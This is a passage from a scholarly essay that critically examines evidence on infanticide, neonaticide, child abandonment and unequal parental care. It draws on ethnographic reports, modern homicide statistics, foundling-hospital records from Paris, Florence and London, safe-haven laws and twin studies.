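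No population could have kept this up for long without bringing in women from elsewhere. About ten girls would have survived from 96 births, so a woman would have needed to bear nearly ten children to have one surviving daughter, even if no child died of anything else. Rasmussen may have met families who had lived through unusually bad years, or some parents may have exaggerated.

Killing so many daughters is also hard to explain as a way to leave more descendants. If 48 boys and 10 girls grew up and had children only with one another, the girls would average nearly five times as many children each as the boys, because every child has one mother and one father. Parents who kept a daughter would gain more grandchildren than parents who kept a son, unless many of the boys died before they could marry or raising a daughter took far more resources.

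Another proposed explanation is that societies at war raised fewer girls because they needed as many fighting men as possible. *Infanticide* describes a survey of more than 600 societies in which William Divale found more boys than girls up to the age of about 15. But this surplus could have causes other than killing. More girls than boys could have died of neglect, census-takers could have missed some girls, and girls who married early may have been recorded as adults. The explanation also doesn't show why any one couple would give up a daughter, since they would bear the burden of raising an extra warrior while the whole group would share his protection.

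In northern India, dowry and inheritance seem more relevant than food or war. A daughter reduces her family's wealth where her parents must pay a dowry when she marries and land passes through sons. In the eighteenth century the British found people there who killed newborn daughters and spoke openly about it. The British outlawed the practice in 1870. More than a century later, researchers reported that some families were using amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus, to learn the sex and then aborting daughters. These parents rejected a daughter before they could know anything about her except her sex.

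Not all rules about a child's sex favour sons. Under the Tapirapé limit, a couple with two living sons would have had to give up a third son but could have kept a daughter.

### How far the reports can be trusted

Few anthropologists have set out to study infanticide systematically. Brewis writes that the data are sparse because infanticide usually happens in private and parents may not want to talk about it. Hagen women often passed off an abortion as a miscarriage or stillbirth. Among the Pomo of California, evidence was hard to get even where researchers strongly suspected infanticide. Some of the 21 societies in Daly and Wilson's sample without reported infanticide may therefore have practised it and hidden it.

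Other reports probably exaggerate. Missionaries and officials had reasons to stress customs they hoped to abolish, and people sometimes accuse their neighbours of things they have never seen them do. Grubb's remark that the Lengua killed both twins "generally, if not invariably" is a missionary's impression, not based on a count of births. Alma Gottlieb described the killing of Beng babies born with a tooth in precolonial times, so she was reporting what people told her about the past. These doubts apply to the cases against the theory as much as to those that support it.

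Evidence of selective neglect is weaker still. Brewis describes it as largely circumstantial, anecdotal or second-hand, and often based on what the researcher inferred from watching parents. If a child gets too little protein, falls ill with diarrhoea and dies of dehydration, an anthropologist who arrives later cannot easily tell how much the parents' behaviour contributed.

Birth histories can provide counts rather than impressions, but few exist. Hawks reports in *High adult mortality in some contemporary hunter-gatherers* that researchers had published interview-based life tables for only four recent hunter-gatherer societies, including the Ache and the !Kung (also known as the Ju/'hoansi), before they added the Hiwi of Venezuela. The Hiwi had higher death rates than the African groups, so even these few societies differ too much for any one to represent human life before farming.

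Even an honest and accurate report of someone's reason may not identify the cause. People tend to explain a painful act with reasons their community accepts. If Ache custom allowed a mother to give up a baby for lack of milk but not because she was exhausted, exhausted mothers would have cited a lack of milk. A coder would then record the accepted reason, and the theory would appear to predict mothers' behaviour when it had predicted only the reasons they gave.

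Birth histories can help to show whether the reasons people give predict which babies are killed. Suppose women in one society say they kill babies born too soon after a sibling, and an anthropologist records 100 births within two years of the previous one and 400 after a longer gap. If mothers killed 20 babies in the first group and 8 in the second, the rates would be 20 and 2 per cent, which would support the women's explanation. If the rates were the same, the stated reason would not predict who died. Even in the first case, 80 of the 100 closely spaced babies would not have been killed, and the anthropologist could ask whether their mothers had more help.

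## Timing: the first day, bonding and delayed personhood

Few anthropologists have collected birth histories, but governments that register births and deaths can count infant homicides across a whole country. Their registers contain little information about why someone killed an infant, though they record the infant's age, often to the day, and the mother's age. Both ages are relevant to the hypothesis that a mother is most likely to give up an infant before she becomes attached to it.

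### The day of birth

The largest counts come from the United States. Figures in *Variation in Homicide Risk During Infancy*, a report by the CDC, the US public health agency, imply that from 1989 to 1998 there were 243 homicides on the day of birth, 27 on the second day and about five on each of the next five days. Wilson, Klevens and colleagues counted 81 homicides on the day of birth from 2008 to 2017 in *Infant Homicides Within the Context of Safe Haven Laws*.

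Both reports use rates per 100,000 person-years to compare one day with the rest of a year. The rate for the day of birth is the number of deaths expected if 100,000 infants faced that day's risk for a whole year.

| | 1989–1998 | 2008–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Homicides on the day of birth | 243 | 81 |
| Rate on the day of birth | 222.2 | 74.0 |
| Rate over the rest of the first year | about 7.5 | about 6.9 |
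| Share of infant homicides that fell on the day of birth | 7.3% | 2.8% |

The risk on the day of birth was therefore about 30 times the average for later infancy in the first period and about 11 times in the second. Wilson and colleagues give a smaller multiple, 5.4, because they compare newborns with the age group at next highest risk, which is people aged 20 to 24 according to CDC figures. The absolute risk is tiny, with 81 deaths among about 40 million births in the later period, or roughly one in 490,000.

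The fall between the two periods may be smaller than it looks. Wilson and colleagues included only infants whose birth and death certificates they could match, which left out 68 homicides. A baby whose mother hid the birth is especially likely to lack a birth certificate. If all 68 had died on the day of birth, the later rate would be about 136, and the fall would be 39 per cent instead of 67. The earlier report also left out 81 homicides because the date of birth was missing, so the true change is uncertain.

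CDC (2023) found no significant trend in overall infant homicide in the United States from 2017 to 2020. Gotkine (2023) reports an average of 267 a year in *2017 to 2020 saw 1,067 homicides of infants in U.S*.

Killings are also concentrated early in life in other countries. *Infanticide in England and Wales* reports that 21 per cent of the infants killed there between 1982 and 1988 died on their first day, and another 13 per cent before they were a month old. By the last quarter of the first year, an infant's risk was no higher than anyone else's. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, reports that in the year to March 2025 children under one still had the highest homicide rate of any single year of age, although the 19 victims are too few to break down by day of age.

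Differences between countries are harder to interpret. *Repeated neonaticide* reports rates of 2.59 killings per 100,000 live births in Austria and 0.8 in Finland, compared with about 0.2 in the United States from 2008 to 2017. Austrian women may have killed newborns more often, but the police may also have found more of the bodies. If a woman hides both her pregnancy and the body, the killing goes unrecorded. Doctors can also mistake a stillbirth for a killing, or a killing for sudden infant death.

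### Hidden pregnancies and later killings

Killings on the first day, or neonaticides, differ from later ones in who commits them and where. The psychiatrist Phillip Resnick coined the term, as *The Prevalence and Characteristics of Intrafamilial Child and Adolescent Homicides in Greece* notes. In the English and Welsh records, the mother was a suspect in every neonaticide. Women committed all 28 neonaticides in the Austrian and Finnish study. Later in infancy, men kill about as many infants as women do, or more. Statistics Canada reports that mothers committed 51 per cent of killings of infants by family members between 1998 and 2007, and fathers 47 per cent. In American data for 2018 to 2021, *Infanticide and neonaticide* found that the killers of newborns were mostly women and the killers of older infants mostly men.

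Neonaticide often follows a pregnancy that nobody else knew about. Some women know they are pregnant and hide it. Others do not recognise the pregnancy, or recognise it only briefly, and may be surprised by labour. *Denial of reproductive potential* examines such unperceived pregnancies among Austrian women who killed newborns. The difference affects whether we can say that these women decided against an infant. A woman who hid her pregnancy for months had time to think about what to do, but one who never recognised it may have had only the minutes after the birth, when she was alone and in pain.

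Wilson and colleagues list different circumstances for later killings, among them abuse, a frustrated caregiver and mental illness in the mother. Ciani and Fontanesi's Italian study supports this contrast, as it found no psychopathology in mothers who had killed newborns. Court records are a poor test of the contrast. In England and Wales, prosecutors indicted 36 per cent of the mothers suspected of neonaticide, and courts convicted all but two of the indicted mothers of infanticide, an offence based on the assumption that the birth had disturbed the mother's mind. A court may accept that assumption out of sympathy, so the verdict does not establish that she was ill.

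Infant homicides in the United States also have a second peak, which came in week 8 of life in the earlier period and week 11 in the later one. The CDC report suggests a link with crying, which is heaviest between weeks 6 and 8, but the week 11 peak fits that explanation less well. A parent who shakes a screaming baby in a rage is not withholding care to save it for another child, so these deaths provide little evidence about conditional investment.

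### The mother's age

Daly and Wilson used Canadian police records from the 1970s and early 1980s to study killings by parents. The risk that a mother would kill her child was by far highest in the child's first year and then dropped steeply. They had predicted this, because a child that has survived longer has better prospects and would take longer to replace. Younger mothers were also more likely than older mothers to kill an infant, as the theory of residual reproductive value predicts.

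But the young mothers were also more often single. Between 1977 and 1983, unmarried women had 12 per cent of Canadian babies but committed over half of the 64 killings of infants by their mothers that police recorded. Their rate was at least seven times that of married women. An unmarried mother of 18 may have killed her infant because she had no help, because she could expect more children later, or because she feared her parents.

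The American figures have the same difficulty. Wilson and colleagues found 18.7 homicides per 100,000 person-years among infants of mothers under 20, 9.1 for mothers in their twenties and 2.6 for mothers aged 30 or older. Infants of unmarried mothers had about 4.5 times the rate of those with married mothers, and infants whose mothers had not finished high school had about 12 times the rate of those whose mothers had a graduate degree. These rates include killings by fathers and boyfriends, so they measure the danger to a young mother's infant rather than how often she kills it herself. The figures also combine all mothers aged 30 or older, although the number of further children a woman can expect falls fast after that age.

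Women past their teens also commit neonaticide. The 44 Austrian women who had killed one newborn were 25.6 years old on average, four years younger than Austrian mothers in general. Four others, with an average age of 30.8, had killed 11 newborns between them. If age mattered because older women can expect fewer future children, these four should have been the least likely to kill again. They are too few to refute the prediction, but they suggest that something about the woman or her situation can outweigh her age.

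### Do mothers decide before they become attached?

If attachment takes time to form and then restrains the mother, killings should peak on the first day, as they do. But the same peak could appear without any change in attachment. Suppose 50 women hide their pregnancies, and 45 of them kill the baby at once, before its crying gives them away. The other five keep theirs. Killings would fall from 45 on the first day to almost none on the second because few women who wanted to hide a baby would still have one. The ninefold drop between the first and second days in the American data seems to fit this explanation better than one in which attachment grows over days of nursing.

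Place of birth gives another reason for doubt. Of the 81 infants killed on the day of birth between 2008 and 2017, about 53 were born in a home, so at most about 28 were born in a hospital, out of some 39 million hospital births. Women who give birth in a hospital have had no more time to become attached than other women, yet they almost never kill a newborn. Hospital staff would stop many who tried, but their presence is unlikely to be the only thing restraining millions of women. Most have probably wanted the baby, or at least accepted it, for months before the birth.

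In 1972 the American paediatricians Marshall Klaus and John Kennell reported a more direct test of the effect of early contact, with 28 first-time mothers. Half followed the hospital's routine of a glimpse of the baby at birth and then short visits for feeding. The other half had 16 extra hours with their babies over the first three days. A month later, the mothers with extra contact soothed their babies more during a medical examination, and fondled them and looked into their faces more during feeding. Klaus and Kennell proposed that mothers have a sensitive period just after birth, when contact has an unusually strong and lasting effect on attachment. Goats seemed to offer a precedent, since a mother separated from her kid at birth will often reject it later, but will usually accept it if she had a few minutes with it first.

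The claim helped change hospital routines, but later research gave it little support. In 1980 Marilyn Svejda, Joseph Campos and Robert Emde randomly assigned 30 mothers to extra or routine contact and took care to keep them from knowing that they were getting special treatment. They found no reliable difference in how the mothers behaved with their babies. Reviewers in the following years judged that any effects were small and usually faded. Klaus and Kennell softened the claim in 1982 and wrote that people have several routes to attachment. Adoptive parents, for example, can become attached to a child they first meet months after its birth.

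Most of these experiments measured affection, not whether mothers gave up their infants. Two larger trials with poor American mothers, both published in 1980, looked at abuse and neglect. Susan O'Connor and colleagues found fewer cases of neglect, abuse and other serious failures of care among mothers who had kept their babies in their hospital rooms, though there were few cases in either group. Earl Siegel and colleagues found that extra contact made no difference to reports of abuse and neglect. Killings are too rare to be a practical outcome for a trial. At the American rate of about 7 infant homicides per 100,000, halving them would prevent three or four deaths among 100,000 families.

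In *Mother Nature* (1999), Hrdy argues that a human mother's commitment grows gradually as she nurses and holds her baby, and that a woman who gives up her baby usually does so before that commitment is strong. Her version of the hypothesis does not require a sensitive period, so the failure of Klaus and Kennell's claim does not refute it. It fits the evidence from mice, in which repeated contact with pups makes care harder to disrupt, and from the captive tamarins that abandoned their infants within 72 hours.

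Hrdy's account is harder to test in people because contact and commitment affect each other. A woman who nurses for a week and then keeps her baby may have become attached by nursing, or may have nursed because she already meant to keep it. Weekly counts of killings by mothers, separate from those by men, would help. The account predicts that these killings fall gradually after the first days among mothers who nurse, and more slowly among mothers who have little contact with their babies. If they fell at the same rate in both groups, nursing would not be what protects the infant.

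### When a newborn becomes a person

Many societies have customs that mark a newborn as not yet a full member. The Romans named a girl on her eighth day and a boy on his ninth. Plutarch, writing around AD 100, credited the early king Numa with a rule that nobody should mourn a child under three. The anthropologist David Lancy gathered many more cases in a cross-cultural survey, *Babies Aren't Persons* (2014), and argued that delayed personhood is common where infants often die. Brewis collects examples from fieldwork with the following peoples:

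| People | When the child counts as a person | Year of the fieldworker's report |
|---|---|---|
| !Kung, southern Africa | Its mother comes back from the place of birth | 1979, 1981 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | After it first nurses | 1981 |
| Ifaluk, Micronesia | When it receives a name | 1985 |
| Enga, New Guinea | When it looks likely to survive | 1982 |
| Admiralty Islanders | When it eats its first cooked meal | 1979 |
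| Marshall Islanders | On its first birthday | 1985 |
| Ayoreo, Bolivia and Paraguay | When it begins to walk or talk | 1984 |

On one reading, such customs make it easier to kill an infant because the people who do it do not believe they are killing a person. Brewis reports that in societies that allow infanticide, it almost always happens within a day or two of birth. Where people may kill older infants, the age limit tends to coincide with a ceremony that marks a new stage of life. The Bimin-Kuskusmin of New Guinea killed one twin at birth because they did not believe twins were properly human.

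The other reading is that the customs soften grief in places where many infants die whatever their parents do. The length of the delay could help distinguish the two readings. The delay should end soon after the age at which people kill infants if the custom serves to permit killing, but last through the months when infants most often die of disease if it serves to protect parents from grief.

Among the !Kung and the Machiguenga, the delay in granting personhood ends within hours or days, long before the danger from disease has passed, so it can't have done much to shield parents from grief. That explanation fits much better for the Marshall Islanders, who wait until the first birthday, and the Enga, who wait for signs that the child will survive. The Ayoreo delay is ambiguous because it covers the riskiest months but the Ayoreo also killed newborns.

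A stronger test would compare societies where many infants die but parents rarely kill them with societies where infant deaths and infanticide are both common. If both groups delay personhood for equally long, the delay's main purpose is probably not to permit killing. Lancy's cases alone cannot settle this, because a collection of societies that delay personhood does not show how many societies with similar death rates do not delay it. Some customs may also have a purpose unrelated to death, such as introducing the baby to its father's kin.

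Fieldworkers may also read too much into the word "person". Brewis notes that many use "person" and "human" interchangeably, and that a child may gain standing as a person gradually. Parents can still have strong feelings for a child who lacks full standing. Ayoreo women worried about sick babies who could not yet walk. Enga parents told stories in which they met the children they had abandoned and the children forgave them. The anthropologist who recorded these stories took them as a sign of unhappiness and guilt. A rule like Numa's would have been pointless if Roman parents had not mourned their infants.

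### Scheper-Hughes and her critics

The best-known dispute over these questions concerns the shantytown in north-east Brazil where Nancy Scheper-Hughes worked, first as a health worker in the 1960s and again as an anthropologist from 1982. The mothers she interviewed averaged 9.5 pregnancies and had lost an average of 3.5 children. She described women who held back from a new baby until it seemed likely to live. They gave less food and attention to infants who were listless and passive, often from chronic hunger, even though these infants needed care most. Mothers called the condition *doença de criança*, or child sickness, and did not try to cure it because they believed such a child was already dying and was better let go.

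Scheper-Hughes explained this by a delay in attachment, which protected women from repeated loss. A local view of the infant as "significantly less human than the grown child or adult" made the delay possible. She also thought that a mother's diagnosis could bring about the death it predicted. One of her own cases, in which the diagnosis proved wrong, supports this. In the 1960s she took a starving toddler called Zé from his mother, who had given him up, and fed him until he recovered. When she returned in the 1980s, he was a young man and close to his mother.

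Marilyn Nations and Linda-Anne Rebhun, who had also done fieldwork in north-east Brazil, disputed her account in 1988. They argued that the mothers were deeply attached to their children and coped with pain by showing little emotion. The title of their paper, *Angels with Wet Wings Won't Fly*, refers to a local belief that a mother's tears wet the wings of her dead baby and keep it from reaching heaven. A woman who believes this has a reason not to cry even when she is grieving. They also pointed out that mothers diagnosed child sickness in children of up to about seven, and a delay in attachment after birth can hardly explain why a mother stops seeking treatment for a six-year-old.

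Their argument about grief is convincing, but it does not refute the claim that mothers withheld care. A woman can love a child, stop treating it because she thinks it will die, and mourn it afterwards. Nations and Rebhun also replied that mothers made the diagnosis mainly in children who were very likely to die even with medical help. If so, the mothers were withdrawing care from the children it could help least, as the theory of conditional care predicts. If many of the children could have lived, as Zé did, then hunger had made treatable infants look hopeless.

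Neither side had the survival figures needed to tell which of these was more common. Brewis objects that Scheper-Hughes did not measure how far the mothers' behaviour raised death rates. To settle the matter, researchers would have to offer food and treatment to every child whose mother had made the diagnosis and count how many recovered. They would also learn whether the mothers resumed care once a child began to improve, as Zé's mother did.

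## Historical archives: wet-nursing, abandonment and foundling hospitals

The dispute over the Brazilian shantytown lacked survival figures, but such figures exist for eighteenth-century Europe because police, parishes and hospitals kept track of infants whose mothers did not nurse them. These records also cover far more infants than any anthropologist could study. One London hospital took in more than 15,000 babies in under four years. But its officials promised parents anonymity, so they seldom learned why a parent had given up a child.

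### What the clerks wrote down

A hospital clerk usually noted where and when somebody left the child, what it was wearing and any message that came with it, according to the history site Not Even Past. *The survival prospects of European foundlings in the eighteenth century* (Levene, 2006) is based on such registers from London and Florence. Neither hospital recorded directly whether the parents were married, so Levene inferred it from clues such as whether anyone gave the father's name. The clerks did not record birth weight either, so historians can't check whether parents gave up their weakest babies. Hospitals could also adjust their published death rates to look more successful.

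*Infant-feeding practices and infant survival by familial wealth in London, 1752–1812* notes that country parishes near London buried many nurse children before 1750. However, burial registers omit the children who went home alive.

Abandonment rates for whole cities can mislead too. The historian John Boswell estimated that between 1750 and 1789 parents abandoned 20 to 30 per cent of babies in Paris and about a third in Lyon. *On Preindustrial Child Abandonment* argues that dividing the number of foundlings by the city's births overstates the rate, because many foundlings came from the surrounding countryside. In Levene's records, about two in five foundlings were born outside the city. If the same was true of Paris, its rate would fall to between 12 and 18 per cent.

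### The Paris nursing trade

By the police's count, women other than the mother nursed 20,000 of the 21,000 babies born in Paris in 1780. Rich families hired live-in nurses. Most of the others were working families who needed the wife's labour in the shop or workshop, so they sent the baby to a nurse in a village. Carriers took the babies there by cart or in baskets on mules, and police reports mention babies who fell out or went missing on the way.

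Hrdy compares the infants' chances under each arrangement, mainly from figures collected by the historian George Sussman.

| Arrangement | Infants who survived |
|---|---|
| Nursed at home by the mother or a live-in nurse | About 80% |
| Sent to a village nurse whom the parents paid | 60–70% |
| Left at the foundling hospital, 1781 | 14% to age one, 8% to age eight |

The foundling figures come from Hrdy's notes. Her main text gives a higher survival rate, with 10 to 40 per cent of foundlings reaching their eighth birthday. On either figure, foundlings did far worse than the other babies, but the groups differed in more than nursing. Families that could house a nurse also had better food and more room, so their babies would probably have done well anyway.

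Hrdy finds that survival rose almost in a straight line with the amount parents paid. About a tenth of parents stopped paying, and the nurse then handed the baby to a foundling hospital. Babies whose parents had paid for six months were about twice as likely to survive as those abandoned at birth. That comparison overstates the effect of payment, since a baby handed over at six months had already survived the most dangerous part of infancy.

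A Paris artisan earned 20 to 25 livres a month and his wife about half that, while a village nurse charged seven or eight. If the wife could not work with the baby at home, sending it to a nurse left the couple only a few livres better off each month.

Mothers who sent a baby to a wet nurse also had their next one sooner, because they were not breastfeeding. In Lyon, the wives of butchers and silk-makers gave birth almost every year and commonly had 12 to 16 children. Suppose one woman nursed six babies and 80 per cent survived infancy, while another sent twelve to wet nurses and 65 per cent survived. The first would have about five surviving children and the second about eight, though the second would have lost about four babies rather than one. Wet-nursing could therefore leave a couple with more surviving children even though many infants died because of it. It also harmed mothers, and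 Hrdy lists anaemia, prolapse of the womb and early death among the results. Nothing suggests that these couples wanted so many children.

### One infant in Florence

The Spedale degli Innocenti in Florence opened in 1445 and took in every baby who arrived. Levene's figures for 1777 show what typically happened to a girl born there to an unmarried mother that July.

1. Somebody, perhaps a midwife, carried her to the hospital on the day of her birth, as happened to 59 per cent of that year's foundlings. The person put her in the *ruota*, a wheel in the wall that turned to bring her inside, and left unseen.
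2. A clerk entered her in the register with anything that came with her. The American describes tarot cards, medallions and pictures of saints at an Italian hospital, all cut in half. The mother kept the other half so that she could reclaim the child.
3. The girl waited for a country nurse. The hospital had some nurses of its own, but not enough to breastfeed every baby. Only 41 per cent of the year's infants ever went to an outside nurse, and summer arrivals who did waited 69 days on average, perhaps because women were busy with the harvest.
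4. If she lived to be weaned, she came back to the hospital, which later placed her with a family until she married or left its care.

She would probably have died within months. Of the 814 infants who entered in 1777, 86 per cent died in the hospital's care, and relatives reclaimed 5.5 per cent.

In 1779 the hospital raised nurses' pay. By 1782 it was finding nurses for 80 per cent of its infants, most of them within a week, and deaths in the first year fell sharply. But to afford the higher wage it had cut the nursing period from 18 months to 12, and more children died in their second year. It lengthened the period to 15 months in 1786.

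| Hospital and date of entry | Infants studied | First-year death rate | Died in the hospital's care | Reclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florence, 1777 | 814 | 84% | 86% | 5.5% |
| Florence, 1782 | 897 | 60% | 81% | 9.9% |
| London, 1756–60 | 1,484 | 68% | 70% | 1.1% |

The London Foundling Hospital placed 85 per cent of its infants with nurses, three quarters of them within a week, yet 70 per cent of its infants died. Outside the hospital, about 35 per cent of London's infants died in their first year. Foundlings often arrived sick, and illegitimate babies were less likely to survive wherever they lived, so the hospital caused only part of the difference. London infants who waited there two to six days for a nurse were about a third more likely to die than those who left on the day they arrived.

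How foundlings were fed strongly affected whether they survived. *An Historical Account of the Statistics and the Moral Condition of Foundlings*, a medical review from 1842, gives the example of a French hospital that was short of nurses and fed babies by hand. Of its 244 newborns, 197 died within a year, compared with 54 of 153 at Parthenay. Officials tended to blame the nurses for such deaths, and most historians have agreed. Kertzer, Sigle and White (1999), in *Childhood mortality and quality of care among abandoned children in nineteenth-century Italy*, dispute this using the records of 3,615 foundlings in Bologna.

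### Which children parents gave up

If parents abandoned children because they could not feed them, abandonment should have risen with the price of grain, but the evidence for this is indirect. Historians of the Innocenti think that married couples left children there more often when work was scarce or disease was spreading. Galloway (1986) found that when wheat prices rose in Rouen between 1681 and 1787, births fell steeply in poor parishes and hardly at all in rich ones. This fall in births makes foundling counts harder to interpret. If births among the poor fell from 1,000 to 800 in a bad year and the hospital still took in 200 babies, admissions would be flat even though the share of babies abandoned had risen from 20 to 25 per cent.

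Many foundlings had married parents. Levene classes 30 per cent of the London infants as legitimate. In Florence the share was 48 per cent in 1777, 32 per cent in 1782 and 72 per cent in 1792–94. Poor records may explain some of this change. When parents reclaimed children who had entered the Innocenti in 1841, 181 infants whom the hospital had taken for illegitimate turned out to be legitimate.

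Unmarried mothers gave up their babies sooner than married mothers did. In Florence in 1777, illegitimate infants entered the foundling hospital at an average age of 5 days, and legitimate infants at 20 days. Kertzer argues that priests and midwives in Italy watched unmarried pregnant women and made them surrender the baby at once to protect the family's honour. English parishes, by contrast, paid relief to unmarried mothers and pursued the fathers for money. In London, illegitimate infants were 40 days old on average when they reached the hospital.

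The evidence on birth order is limited. Hrdy reports that some French parents had the heir nursed at home and sent later children away. In two rural districts near Florence, families that gave up more than one child to the Innocenti gave up 46 per cent of all their babies, so they regularly used abandonment to limit household size.

Parents showed little consistent preference for either sex. The Florentine hospital took in 79 boys for every 100 girls in 1744, 101 in 1777 and 94 in 1782. In London, girls made up 62 per cent of the infants whom Levene could identify as legitimate, perhaps because some married couples preferred to keep sons. Boys were also more likely to die before they were old enough for their parents to bring them in.

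### Hospitals that drew in more children

The London hospital normally chose at most a few hundred infants a year. In 1756 Parliament agreed to fund it on condition that it accepted every baby, and admissions rose to about 4,000 a year until the funding stopped in 1760. Even without open admission, parents would not have kept all of the extra infants. Some would have been left on doorsteps, and parish officers sent others to save the cost of supporting them.

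As more parents in Paris left babies at the foundling hospitals, the hospitals needed more nurses and competed for them with paying families, which raised fees. Parents had to look further away and accept worse nurses, and some could not keep up the payments, so their babies became foundlings too.

Italy provides a better test because its provinces closed their foundling wheels at different times between 1863 and 1882. *When Mercy Became Planning* (Molteni and Freschi, 2026) introduces research that compares provinces before and after closure with those whose wheels were still open. Abandonment fell by about 55 per cent, so easy, anonymous surrender seems to have accounted for roughly half of it. However, some parents may have left babies where officials did not count them, and babies kept at home were not necessarily well fed.

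### Indifference, triage or misjudgement

Edward Shorter concluded from the Paris figures that mothers who sent their babies away "did not care". Elisabeth Badinter questioned maternal instinct but did not deny that mothers could love their children. Nineteenth-century reformers had gone further than either, treating wet-nursing as legal infanticide.

The payments are strong evidence against the reformers' view. A couple who wanted a baby dead could leave it at the foundling hospital for nothing, but most paid a nurse about a fifth of their joint income. Indifference is harder to rule out, since a parent might pay mainly for respectability. Parents' notes suggest that at least some cared. According to *Nobody's Children* (2012), parents asked for a particular name, or for the nurses not to swaddle the child, and sent prayers and thanks. But parents who left no note may have felt differently.

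Hrdy interprets the same evidence as triage. In her view, mothers adjusted what they spent on each child to what they could afford, much as working parents now look for the best childcare within their means. This fits the evidence on payments and on heirs kept at home. But survival would rise with payment even if every couple spent all it could, so the pattern does not show that parents were weighing one child against another. If they were practicing triage in the strict sense, they would also have given up the infants whom care would help least, and we can't test that from the registers.

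Hrdy's best evidence that nursing strengthens a mother's commitment comes from La Maternité, a Paris charity hospital where 24 per cent of mothers abandoned their newborns in 1831. Reformers made a group of poor mothers stay and breastfeed for eight days, and the proportion fell to 10 per cent. But the mothers also received food and shelter during those eight days, and nobody knows how many gave up the child later.

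The London infants complicate this part of her argument. Only 23 per cent entered the hospital in their first week. Most of the rest had probably been breastfed for weeks, and many of their parents left notes saying they had given up the child only when they had no choice. Nursing may make a mother less willing to give up her baby, but it did not stop these parents from doing so when they had no money.

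A third possibility is that parents expected the child to live and meant to come back for it. Reclaim rates were low partly because so many children died. In Florence in 1777, only about 14 per cent of infants survived the hospital's care. Relatives took back 5.5 per cent of all infants, or nearly two in five of the survivors. In 1782 they took back more than half of the survivors. Other parents may have come back to find that the child had died. In London, however, relatives reclaimed fewer than one survivor in twenty-five.

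Parents could easily have underestimated the danger, since the nurses lived far away and the hospitals had reason to hide how many children died. That excuse is weaker for the families near Florence who gave up child after child. The three explanations probably apply to different people. Many married Florentines seem to have used the hospital as a temporary refuge, working Parisians bought the care they could afford, and unmarried Italian mothers often had little say. The evidence for indifference is the weakest, although some of these thousands of parents were surely indifferent.

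### Baby hatches and safe-haven laws

Modern governments have revived the foundling wheel. Texas passed the first American safe-haven law in 1999, and by 2008 every state let a parent hand over an unharmed newborn, usually at a hospital or fire station, without prosecution. Since 2016 some states have also allowed baby boxes, which are heated or cooled compartments in an outside wall with an alarm that calls staff. Semuels (2025) reports in Time that communities have installed more of the boxes, which cost over $16,000 each, since the Supreme Court allowed states to ban abortion in 2022.

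The Charlotte Lozier Institute, which opposes abortion, counts 5,068 infants surrendered under these laws and credits the laws with the fall in killings on the day of birth. But Wilson and colleagues, whose figures it uses, compared only the years before and after the laws, so other changes over that period could explain the fall. States that accept older infants did not have clearly lower homicide rates, and 92 per cent of the infants killed were already too old for surrender in their state. The number of surrenders also doesn't equal the number of lives saved, because some of these parents, as in Italy, might otherwise have kept the child or arranged an adoption.

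*The State-Level Association Between Safe Haven Laws and Rates of Infant Mortality* (2026) reports higher infant mortality in states where only the mother may surrender the baby and where the law does not protect parents from prosecution. This is weak evidence about the laws because the researchers tested 16 features of them on only 50 states, and most infant deaths result from birth defects, prematurity and other causes that surrender could not prevent.

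Unsafe abandonment is a more relevant outcome. Bruce, Lewis and Mercurio, in *Infanticide and Infant Abandonment* (2025), cite 1,639 infants illegally abandoned between 1999 and 2022, of whom 934 died. Semuels gives a figure of 22 infants for 2025 up to October, of whom 11 died. There are so few cases a year nationwide that a state could halve its deaths by installing boxes and no one could tell the drop from chance.

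Bruce and colleagues count 52 infants left in baby boxes and two deaths associated with them. One was a mother who died of an overdose hours after leaving her baby. The other was the infant of a teenager who had given birth alone and tried to breastfeed; the infant was already dead when staff opened the box. Because baby boxes don't help women during birth, Bruce and colleagues recommend confidential birth, which lets a woman deliver in hospital without giving her name.

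Austria has allowed anonymous birth since 2001. Mommyish's *Neonaticide Is On The Decline & Safe Havens For Desperate Moms*, citing Reuters, reports that killings of newborns fell by 57 per cent, to 3.1 per 100,000 births, but adds that this does not prove the law is responsible. With about 80,000 births a year in Austria, that is a fall from roughly six known killings a year to two or three. The law also cannot help every woman at risk. Some of the Austrian women who killed newborns had not realised they were pregnant, so they had no reason to arrange a hospital birth.

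## Surveys and family records: unequal care by health, disability and kinship

Foundling registers record only the children whose parents gave them up. Most parents keep all their children but may still treat them unequally. Researchers study this by asking, for example, whether the mother breastfed each child, how much time she spends with each and what the family pays for each child's schooling. Giving one child less than another is favouritism, but most surveys do not measure the risk of death, so they can't show whether the favouritism amounts to selective neglect.

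### Comparing children in the same family

A simple comparison of healthy and sickly children can mislead, because sickly children are more often born to poor parents. Suppose 100 rich mothers each have two heavy babies and breastfeed them all, while 100 poor mothers each have two light babies and breastfeed none. Across the 400 children, birth weight predicts breastfeeding perfectly, yet no mother has treated her two children differently.

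Comparing siblings avoids this problem because they share background factors such as their parents' education. *Low Birth Weight and Parental Investment* (Lynch and Brooks, 2013) compared children both between and within families, using an American sample of 8,550 children and 1,450 twins. Children in poor health were breastfed less and received less high-quality attention. But when the researchers measured health by low birth weight, they found no evidence that parents favoured either the stronger or the weaker child. They attributed the gap in care to differences between families.

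Siblings can still differ in ways that affect both their health and their care. If a father loses his job between two births, the second baby may be smaller and its mother may have less time for it. Twins share the pregnancy and the family's circumstances, but parents may find it hard to treat them differently even if they want to. A mother who takes one twin to be vaccinated will usually take the other too.

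In the best-known twin study of favouritism by health, published in 1992, the psychologist Janet Mann observed only seven pairs of premature twins at home with their mothers. She recorded how often each mother kissed, held, soothed, talked to and played with each twin. At four months about half the mothers did more of this with the healthier twin, and the rest showed no preference. At eight months all seven favoured the healthier twin. If each mother had been equally likely to favour either twin, the chance of this result would have been 1 in 128.

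Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a healthier baby may smile and respond more, which makes it more rewarding to play with. Mann's measure also left out much of the care a sick baby needs. A mother could play more with the healthy twin while spending longer on feeding and medical appointments for the sick one.

In Moilanen and Pennanen's *"Mother's Child" and "Fathers Child" Among Twins*, a study of 234 pairs, parents reported that the mother's favourite had learned to speak earlier and more often led the pair. Mothers may have preferred the more talkative twin, or that twin may have talked earlier because its mother paid it more attention. Favouritism may matter to children even when neither is in danger. Eradus, Leijten and colleagues report in *Parental Differential Warmth, Hostility, and Sibling Differences in Internalizing and Externalizing Behavior* that siblings whose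 parents treat them differently also tend to differ in how well adjusted their behaviour is.

### Reinforcement and compensation

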